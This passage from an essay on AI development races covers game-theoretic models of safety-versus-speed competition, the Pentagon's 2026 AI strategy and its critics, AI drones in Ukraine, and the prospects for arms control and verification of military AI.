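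Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and badly designed rules can increase the danger. AI systems can also act faster than any official. Askell and colleagues give the example of the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms cause in financial markets. When they wrote in 2019, almost no regulation specifically targeted AI. The EU's AI Act has since changed that for civilian systems in Europe.

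Sudden progress would weaken the pressure that customers and courts put on AI companies to make their products safe. If one company made a leap worth many years of ordinary progress, it could profit before customers could react to its products or courts could hear a case. Askell and colleagues think that safeguards which apply before a system exists, such as industry standards or international oversight, would then work better than penalties afterwards.

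Even a company without rivals would face the same ill-informed customers and distant lawsuits. Competition also makes speed more valuable, so companies put into finishing first some of the money and time they would otherwise have spent on safety. Askell and colleagues say companies could keep shifting resources away from safety until winning is barely worth it for the winner.

### Five conditions for cooperation

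Askell and colleagues conclude that companies in this position share an interest in escaping it, and they list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. For developers A and B, high trust concerns how likely A thinks B is to be careful, and each of the other four conditions concerns one of A's scores. The examples below start from the scores in the trust dilemma, where A chose care only if it put the chance of B being careful above two thirds.

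| Condition | Meaning | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A is more confident that B will be careful | The chance that A assigns to it rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 3 becomes 3.5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 1 becomes 1.5 |
| Low advantage | Moving fast alone gains less | 2.5 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worse | 2 becomes 1.5 |

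Each of the four changes in score, on its own, lowers the confidence that A needs from two thirds to one half. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise the 3 and the 1, while a regulator's fines lower the 2.5 and the 2. Under the last condition, slightly paradoxically, companies are more likely to cooperate if they believe a reckless race would end badly for them too. Correcting a developer who wrongly thinks the risks are small can therefore partly substitute for a fine.

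Trust and scores also affect each other. If B sees that A has less to gain from moving fast, B will trust A more, and A may notice and trust B more in return. Distrust can build up in the same way. But in the original prisoner's dilemma, trust alone makes no difference.

Companies could try to bring about these conditions themselves. Askell and colleagues describe two industries that did. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. If that is the reason, self-regulation works best when a government can enforce it, which again raises the concern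 about whether governments will act.

### Safety that pays for itself

One objection is that careless AI doesn't sell, because a customer-service system that invents refunds or a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files is a bad product. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the Oxford model on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. The model excludes this possibility because it deducts every unit of safety from a team's score.

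The objection is right about a good deal of safety work, and Askell and colleagues allow for it. Their argument requires only that the last million dollars spent on safety add less speed than the same million would add elsewhere. A company will do whatever safety work pays for itself, with or without rivals. The race affects safety work that wouldn't pay for itself, such as another month of testing for a failure that is unlikely and would mostly hurt other people. *Against racing to AGI* also assumes that racers give up some safety for an advantage, and treats this assumption as central to the case against racing.

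A stronger form of the objection is that competition can increase safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a large language model and several others compete to sell products based on it. The competing sellers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so they overinvest by the definition above. Plausibly, each uses safety to win customers from the others, and a cartel would save that money. If the sellers decided jointly, their products would be less safe, so cooperation between competitors may not always serve the public. Antitrust law bars companies from agreeing on things like prices for much the same reason.

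The provider of the underlying model, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because some of the value of its safety work goes to the sellers and their customers. Frontier developers are in this position whenever other companies build products on their models. Sellers can therefore spend too much on safety while the model provider in the same market spends too little.

A developer's incentive to prevent harm depends largely on whether the people at risk are its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker incentives when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential victims are third parties, such as people depicted in fake intimate images. A monopoly would share these market failures. The report attributes a narrower problem to competition, which is that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks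 losing market share to less cautious rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established case by case.

### A race without a finish line

In the Oxford model, teams race only once. Each team chooses its safety level, one team wins, and the outcome is either success or disaster. Real AI companies release a new model every few months, and a company that leads one year can fall behind the next.

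Askell and colleagues accept that the case for a definite finish line is speculative, and they think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Repetition makes cooperation easier because a company that cuts corners this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year. Customers, courts and regulators can also respond to one bad release before the next. Askell and colleagues therefore warn that treating the race as a one-shot game is likely to make people too pessimistic.

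A perpetual race still rewards speed, especially when the companies are close together. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that such races tend to leave one firm entrenched in the lead, and that the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap widens. The lead formula implies the same. The dangerous period would then be when several companies are nearly level and none has a secure lead.

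The objection is also weaker if progress becomes very fast. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on being able to punish a cheat in the next round. If a few months' lead could decide the outcome, the companies would be back in something like the one-shot race. So people who disagree about how safe competition is are partly disagreeing about how quickly AI will improve.

The single-race model also includes only one kind of disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. Bova and colleagues note that the arithmetic would be the same for a smaller disaster that hurt all the developers equally, such as an accident that led governments to ban the technology. If an accident would ruin only the company responsible, that company would have a stronger reason to be careful than the others.

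### Nobody has measured enmity

The formula needs a value for enmity, and no one knows what value fits Google's enmity towards OpenAI, or Washington's towards Beijing. The choice matters because, with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent at an enmity of 0.8 and zero at an enmity of 0.2. Capability on the model's scale is just as hard to measure. The model can show whether risk rises or falls when enmity rises or a lead shrinks, but its percentages can't serve as forecasts.

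Some public statements hint at how low or high enmity can be. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A company that meant this would have an enmity near zero towards at least one kind of rival. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials with the same attitude would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Such officials would have an enmity close to 1, and anyone who took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, suggests that such attitudes matter a great deal, because when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state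 that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

The derivation also shows that the leader's safety level depends on the laggard's enmity, not its own. The leader stopped at 0.25 because of what the laggard would do. Even a leader with no enmity would cut its safety to 0.25 if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its rival had an enmity of 0.8. If the rival's true enmity were 0.4, the leader could keep its safety at 0.5. The mistaken belief would lower it to 0.25 and raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

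Rendall and colleagues think the United States may be making this kind of mistake about China. They say China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. If that is correct, American developers do not need to give up safety to stay ahead of China, although they would still have one another to worry about.

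## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

American military officials also worry about how an AI race ends, but they worry most about losing it. They think an army that holds AI back until it is safe may lose to one that did not wait. The main official statement of this view is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued it as a six-page memorandum on 9 January 2026.

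### Speed as the decisive variable

Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". According to Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*, he said the United States was done running a "peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". He tells the department to treat two measurements as decisive: cycle time (roughly, how long it takes to turn a lesson or a new model into something troops can use) and how quickly troops adopt it.

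Seven "pace-setting projects" go first. Each had six months to hold a first demonstration, and each reports monthly on how fast it is deploying AI. Agent Network builds AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial AI models.

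The Pentagon requires the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Contracts must permit "any lawful use" of a model, and the Pentagon later clashed with the AI company Anthropic over limits on lawful uses of its models.

Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with contracting rules, hiring rules and Authorizations to Operate, the approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's reasoning seems to be that troops go without a tool while it is being tested, though he doesn't claim that testing is useless. He wants officials to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war".

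### What "alignment" means in the memorandum

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system does what its makers or users intend. If Hegseth meant the word in this sense, he was accepting some risk that military AI will do things nobody wanted. The Navy repeated the trade-off in its own strategy in July 2026, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the trade-off this way.

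But Hegseth never defines "alignment", and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses it to mean consistency with policy. He describes his orders as "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan, and he requires existing guidance on AI to align with the memorandum. In that sense, imperfect alignment would mean that the department's offices, rules and programmes are not all consistent with policy when a system goes into use.

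The context does not settle which reading is right. The sentence comes from a paragraph about the speed of deployment, which does not mention how models behave. When Hegseth discusses their behaviour elsewhere, he complains about ideological "tuning" and does not mention loss of control. Anyone who quotes the sentence as an admission that the Pentagon will field AI it cannot control is therefore claiming too much. The practical effect is similar under both readings, though. Hegseth treats testing as a blocker in the same memorandum, so some systems will go into use before anyone has finished checking them.

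### Comparing two expected losses

Hegseth gives no figures for either risk, but his claim is a comparison of expected losses. An expected loss is the cost of a bad outcome multiplied by its chance. Suppose an army can field a system now or test it for six more months. Let *d* be the chance that the delay leads to a defeat that the system would have prevented, and *D* the cost of that defeat. Let *f* be the chance of a serious failure that the extra testing would have prevented, and *F* the cost of that failure. Fielding the system now is better if

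*d* × *D* > *f* × *F*.

Both are increases in risk, so they exclude systems that would fail however long the army tested them and wars that would go badly with or without the new system.

Suppose a defeat does 100 units of harm and a failure does 20, and that waiting adds a 3 per cent chance of defeat while haste adds a 10 per cent chance of failure. The expected harm is 3 units from waiting and 2 from haste. Haste is better even though the added chance of failure is more than three times the added chance of defeat. An official can therefore admit that moving fast will cause accidents and still prefer it. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

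| Change to the example | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from haste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% × 100 = 3 | 10% × 20 = 2 | Field it now |
| The rival is further behind | 1% × 100 = 1 | 10% × 20 = 2 | Test first |
| More testing would catch few faults | 3% × 100 = 3 | 2% × 20 = 0.4 | Field it now |
| Each failure also costs civilians 30 | 3% × 100 = 3 | 10% × 50 = 5 | Test first |

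If a defeat is five times as bad as a failure, haste is better whenever *d* is more than a fifth of *f*, which in the unchanged example means above 2 per cent. But *d* is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, because it depends on a future war and on a rival's secret programmes. Nobody can tell a 3 per cent chance of this sort from a 1 per cent chance, though haste is the better choice only at 3 per cent.

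Researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese army. According to The Decoder, the requests show that the army is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition. This makes it plausible that China will have working systems, but it gives little idea of how much a six-month delay would harm the United States.

Hegseth writes that the United States is ahead. This complicates his argument, because in the Oxford model a lead allows a team to be careful. His defenders can reply that America leads in building AI but not necessarily in using it. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, describes how Chinese state projects, competitions and procurement carry civilian AI into the armed forces. It calls the American pace-setting projects a plausible way to leapfrog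 China by learning faster and replacing whatever does not work more quickly. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, adds that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. Better AI models alone would not fix that.

The last row of the table is an externality. Officials who count only the army's losses will field the system now, but they would test it first if they also counted harm to civilians. But waiting can hurt civilians too, if the new system would have been more accurate than the old one. HotNews.ro's *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să* quotes a memorandum from early June 2026 in which President Trump made this argument, saying that properly adopted AI can make strikes more precise and minimize the risk to civilians.

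Which risk is greater also depends on the system. A chatbot that gives a recruiter the wrong form does little harm, while a targeting program's mistake can kill many people. Hegseth applies one ranking of the risks to the whole department, and a single ranking is unlikely to be right for both systems.

### Ukraine's drones

For Ukraine, the likelihood and consequences of falling behind are much less speculative. It is fighting a larger country for its survival, and Kirichenko (2025) reports that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. He adds that AI has raised the accuracy of "first-person view" drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. At that rate each hit takes about 1.25 drones instead of two or three, so an army that gave up this software would need roughly twice as many drones and twice as much pilot time to do the same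 damage.

Electronic jamming makes autonomy valuable because a drone that can finish an attack alone can still succeed after losing contact with its pilot. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off human control. British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

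The war in Ukraine changed Hinton's mind, at least partly. According to HotNews.ro, he used to believe that people should do everything they could to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, and he supported an international ban. Çıtak reports that in June 2026, citing the war, he told NBC News that the matter was more complicated than he had thought. He now thinks that Ukraine is surviving because of drones, and that if this is what modern war looks like, it is very hard to argue that a country should refuse to fight this way.

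Hinton no longer assumes that a state which refuses restraint must be doing wrong, but he did not endorse the Pentagon's approach to testing or suggest that governments have become better at restraining AI. If anything, this change makes his older prediction more believable, because a government has a better reason to keep a weapon it needs to survive than one its defence department simply wants. He also told NBC that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies, whereas in 2024 he had put his hopes in governments.

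Drones are not the same as AI, however. People still fly most of Ukraine's drones, as Dnevnik.hr's *"Kum umjetne inteligencije" promijenio mišljenje o korištenju AI-a u vojne svrhe* notes in its report of the interview. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes part of Ukraine's recent improvement to better use of drones, but much more of it to combining them well with infantry and artillery. Ukraine has said it aims not to limit military AI, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, yet its forces keep a person in the loop as a safety measure because object recognition has sometimes gone wrong.

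The argument is also harder to make for countries that are not fighting for their survival. Ukraine's *d* is high because the enemy is already attacking. When Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, he is in effect asking them to use wartime values for *d* and *D* in every decision, including decisions about systems that no troops in combat are waiting for.

### Unreliable systems lose wars too

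Critics of the strategy object that the two losses are not separate, because an unreliable system can itself cause a defeat. Suppose that one failure in five leads to a defeat, with a loss of 100, while the other four still lead to a loss of 20 each. The average loss per failure rises from 20 to 36, and the expected loss from haste rises from 2 to 3.6. This is more than the loss of 3 from waiting, so someone who cares only about winning should test first.

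War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* explains how this could happen. Language models write fluent recommendations with exact coordinates and ranked targets, so officers may defer to them too readily. After a few bad mistakes, the officers may stop using the system altogether, in which case the army has gained nothing by fielding it early. The article cites a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The questions were not military, so the results are weak evidence of how often a targeting system is wrong, but the wide range is a good reason to test each task separately.

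Deploying AI too quickly can also make a military easier to attack. The Army wants AI agents to defend its networks, but an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the force more exposed than before.

Another objection, made in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, is that the Pentagon's strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and wants them, together with usage figures, to guide future spending. But his monthly reports focus on speed, and the usage figures are poor evidence of value. GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according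 to The Decoder. Collins (2026) notes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon made its use mandatory, so the increase may only show that people follow orders.

### Learning from failures in use

Defenders answer that using a system is the quickest way to find its flaws. Hegseth writes of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", and he expects feedback from operators within days. He also argues that models keep getting more robust. If so, a long approval process can make the army less safe by leaving troops with an older, worse model. War on the Rocks concedes part of this, calling the removal of the old barriers long overdue.

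Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said on a panel in October 2026 that his staff monitor their AI agents daily, retrain them when necessary and give them more autonomy as they prove reliable. For now, a human checks all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said on the same panel that the Army could not shy away from the technology "because of potential fears", since hostile users would adopt it whatever the rules were.

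This is a good answer for failures that somebody notices quickly and can undo, but it is weaker for targeting, where the first failure may kill people and nobody may trace it to the software. An army also has to keep monitoring its systems to learn from their failures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

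Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are firmer. The Pentagon division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. Hegseth's memorandum did not cause all of this, since the council that coordinates the work had already stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025. But a strategy of learning by doing needs staff to collect the lessons, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

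### Results since July 2026

The strategy's first real test was the demonstrations due in July. The department missed its deadline, according to War on the Rocks, and had said nothing about the projects' status.

Smaller results have appeared since. In November, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the GenAI.mil task force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for security at the football World Cup, shortened a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These are the task force's own figures, and Hetrick gave no error rates, so they don't show whether the faster work is as good as the work it replaced.

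Most of the other products are new rules and organisations. The Navy's July strategy moves decisions about risk "to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the strategy also creates an AI War Council, due by the end of December, which will pre-approve wartime changes to the rules for deploying AI.

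On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge have written that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

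## The case that military AI can be limited in part

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think that limits on particular military uses of AI might succeed where a general ban would fail. A general ban would have to cover payroll programs and spare-parts forecasts as well as targeting software. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they compare it to a promise by nineteenth-century states to fight without industry. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that people disagree about what counts as AI, so nobody could tell which states were keeping a promise not to use it.

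Some evidence for partial limits comes from the industrial age. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading military powers met more than fifteen times to discuss limits on weapons. They restricted exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and bombing from the air, but did not try to stop the spread of the chemistry and engines behind them. Some limits held, while others collapsed within a year of war breaking out. Péczeli (2024) has similarly modest hopes for emerging technologies today. She thinks states can adapt arms control to manage competition in these technologies, but not to limit their development.

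### Whether there is an arms race

Limits look less promising if the great powers are already in an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that they were not, using a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. By that definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

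The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and capabilities, but the spending was far too low. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. To raise the whole budget by 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to grow to about $75 billion in one year.

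However, Wallace's test can miss an AI race because it measures whole budgets. A country that paid for AI by buying fewer tanks could race hard without any abnormal growth in its budget. AI spending is also hard to count, as Scharre admits, because AI is part of so many other things.

His figure is also old. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That is more than two and a half times the 2020 estimate, though the two totals are not really comparable because much of the newer one pays for unmanned aircraft. The $13.4 billion was still only about 1.4 per cent of the request, which supports his argument, but nobody can use the 2020 figure to show that there is no arms race in 2026. Showing that there is one would require comparable figures for China, which does not publish them.

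Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the better description, though he does not find that reassuring. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, until commanders can no longer control or end the fighting. Financial regulators now limit flash crashes by automatically halting trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a war.

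### Fear of a race and shortcuts in testing

Armies may also field AI before they finish testing it because they think a rival is about to field its own. This can happen even if the rival isn't racing. Similarly, in the Oxford model, a leader who wrongly believed that its rival was hostile cut its own safety.

Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. In April 2000, a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. Investigators found that the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of that condition. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

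That deadline came from the budget, not from a foreign rival. The Osprey therefore shows that armed forces will cut testing under pressure, but not that fear of China would have the same effect. It is still reasonable to infer that it would. Armed forces tolerate accidents, which caused almost a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. More recently, Hegseth, who does believe in a race, has listed testing among the obstacles to remove.

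Scharre advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race, because such claims give other states a reason to take shortcuts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traced the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence to American sources, had given a broader warning with the philosopher Stephen Cave in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that both the language of a race and any race that follows from it are risky. The language itself can encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and it can make conflict more likely. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

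Officials understandably talk about a race because they are trying to hurry a slow organisation. Scharre accepts this, and he wants the United States to keep competing while admitting the risks. Both papers make arguments about incentives, and neither measures how much testing any army has dropped because officials spoke of a race. But the advice is easy to follow, since a government can buy the same systems on the same schedule without announcing that it is in a race.

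### What makes arms control work

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds or fails depending on how much states want a limit (its desirability) and whether they could keep to it (its feasibility).

States decide how much they want to limit a weapon by weighing its military value against its perceived horror, which can mean cruel injuries, harm to civilians or a threat to stability. Military value usually counts for more. Most states have given up chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon offers the same military value.

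To be feasible, a limit must first be clear enough that everyone knows when someone has crossed it. States must also be able to keep their own forces within it and see whether others are doing the same. A limit is more likely to succeed when fewer states need to agree to it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept some very complicated agreements, partly because only two countries had to agree.

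Whether a limit is legally binding seems to make little difference. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Armies hold back mostly because they fear the same treatment in return.

This account explains the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody can be sure in advance what people will find horrible. States have banned blinding lasers, although Scharre and Lamberth (2022) admit in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer report behind the article, that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him.

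### Poison gas and the bombing of cities

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to avoid both gas attacks and the bombing of each other's civilians. They did not use gas against each other during the war, but their restraint in bombing lasted less than a year. The table shows how the account applies to both cases.

| | Poison gas | Bombing of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Real, since the enemy has to fight in masks | Small, though leaders hoped to wear the enemy down |
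| Perceived horror | Very high | Very high |
| Where the line was | "No gas" | Military targets allowed, civilians not |
| Could forces keep to it? | Yes, because leaders could keep the gas in central stores | Often not, because bombers missed their targets |
| Could the enemy see a violation? | Yes | Yes, but not whether it was deliberate |

In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Poland, which could do little to retaliate. But Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians there in reprisal.

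On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides went on to bomb cities deliberately. Scharre and Lamberth find that each government thought it was retaliating, and that neither had decided bombing cities would be in its interest.

Gas was different because any use of it was a clear violation. Scharre and Lamberth borrow an explanation from the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that "no gas" avoids the questions "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Even enemies who cannot negotiate can both settle on a rule that simple. Germany used gas extensively during the war, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas, so decency does not explain the restraint.

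The two cases involve the same governments in the same war, so they are easier to compare than most. But gas had a clearer rule, better-controlled stocks and more obvious violations, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. It does suggest that a rule on military AI would be fragile if a machine could break it by accident.

### Why software is hard to check

Inspectors of nuclear weapons can often rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for software. A drone looks the same whether or not its program waits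 for a person's approval. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

A state that let inspectors read its program might reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use. It could also install a different program after the inspectors left, which takes much less time than building another missile. Suppose that A and B from the trust dilemma ban some kind of software. A needs to be two thirds sure that B will comply, but is again only 60 per cent sure. If B could pass the inspection and then cheat, a clean result would leave A still 60 per cent sure.

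Lamberth and Scharre suggest that devices on the weapons could report any change in the software. As an invented example, suppose that over a year such a device raises an alarm in half of all cases where a state cheats and, because of routine updates, in 10 per cent of cases where it does not. After a year without an alarm, the chance that B is careful rises from 60 per cent to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 73 per cent, which is enough for A. A device that misses half of all cheating can therefore still prevent a race. But if the alarm goes off, the chance falls to 23 per cent, even if B was only fixing a fault. Lamberth and Scharre worry that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could look like cheating in this way.

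They compare four ways of checking compliance.

| What states would check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software itself | Inspectors read the code, or makers build the permitted code into the hardware | Inspections expose secrets, and updates can undo them |
| Physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, whatever their software | It also bans versions that worry nobody |
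| Behaviour that others can see | Rules for how armed unmanned ships act near other vessels | An update can change the behaviour, and some uses are invisible |
| Computing hardware | Controls on the chips needed to train large models | A trained model needs far less computing power to run |

Technical work since then has dealt more with frontier AI than with weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves limits on autonomous weapons to other researchers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for AI developed and used on a large scale. Two older proposals could also apply to weapons. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker thinks checking AI could become as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if states focus on chips, and Hickey wants developers to make permitted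 and restricted systems easier to tell apart.

For military AI specifically, Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree in advance which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data or logs. They also propose tamper-resistant safeguards and limits on the computing power that goes into military AI. The limits depend on the hypothesis that more computing power makes military systems more dangerous in a predictable way, which Fujimoto and Benz have not yet tested. Such limits would work better for a large model that advises a headquarters than for a drone, which can run a small model trained elsewhere.

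Verification methods help little if governments won't agree to them or use them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even where a treaty permits inspections, states may not ask for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has carried out a "challenge inspection" under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

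Some treaties without oversight have worked, although Wan and colleagues regard them as fragile. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provisions, probably because states could see each other's battleships under construction. An agreement can work without inspectors if violations are visible, but violations in software usually are not.

### Autonomous weapons aimed at people

The ban on blinding lasers is a promising precedent for the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people. States banned lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but kept those that dazzle them temporarily, so they gave up little of military value. They also defined the banned lasers by purpose rather than power, so better lasers have not made the rule obsolete. A ban on weapons designed to pick out people could work the same way, leaving armies free to use autonomous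 weapons against missiles and ships.

The comparison fails on military value. Drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots are useful to Ukraine, and soldiers are among their targets. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it, but that opportunity is disappearing. The number of states is also a problem. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list AI-enabled military systems from seven countries, including Iran, Turkey and Estonia, that are already in use. They add that some drones can switch between attacking with and without a person's approval, so the line between permitted and banned weapons would be unclear.

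States could avoid inspecting software by banning all small armed drones, but Ukraine would then have to give up the weapon its defence most depends on. Armies would give up less under a ban on the software alone, but hardly anyone could check whether they were complying.

Wan and colleagues think willing states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without the others. The Geneva talks on these weapons work by consensus, so any large military power can block them. In 2007, states frustrated by the same rule began separate negotiations to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues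 argue that the treaty has still damaged the reputation of states that use the weapons. That may be true, but a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to show that the largest military powers can restrain themselves.

### AI in nuclear launch decisions

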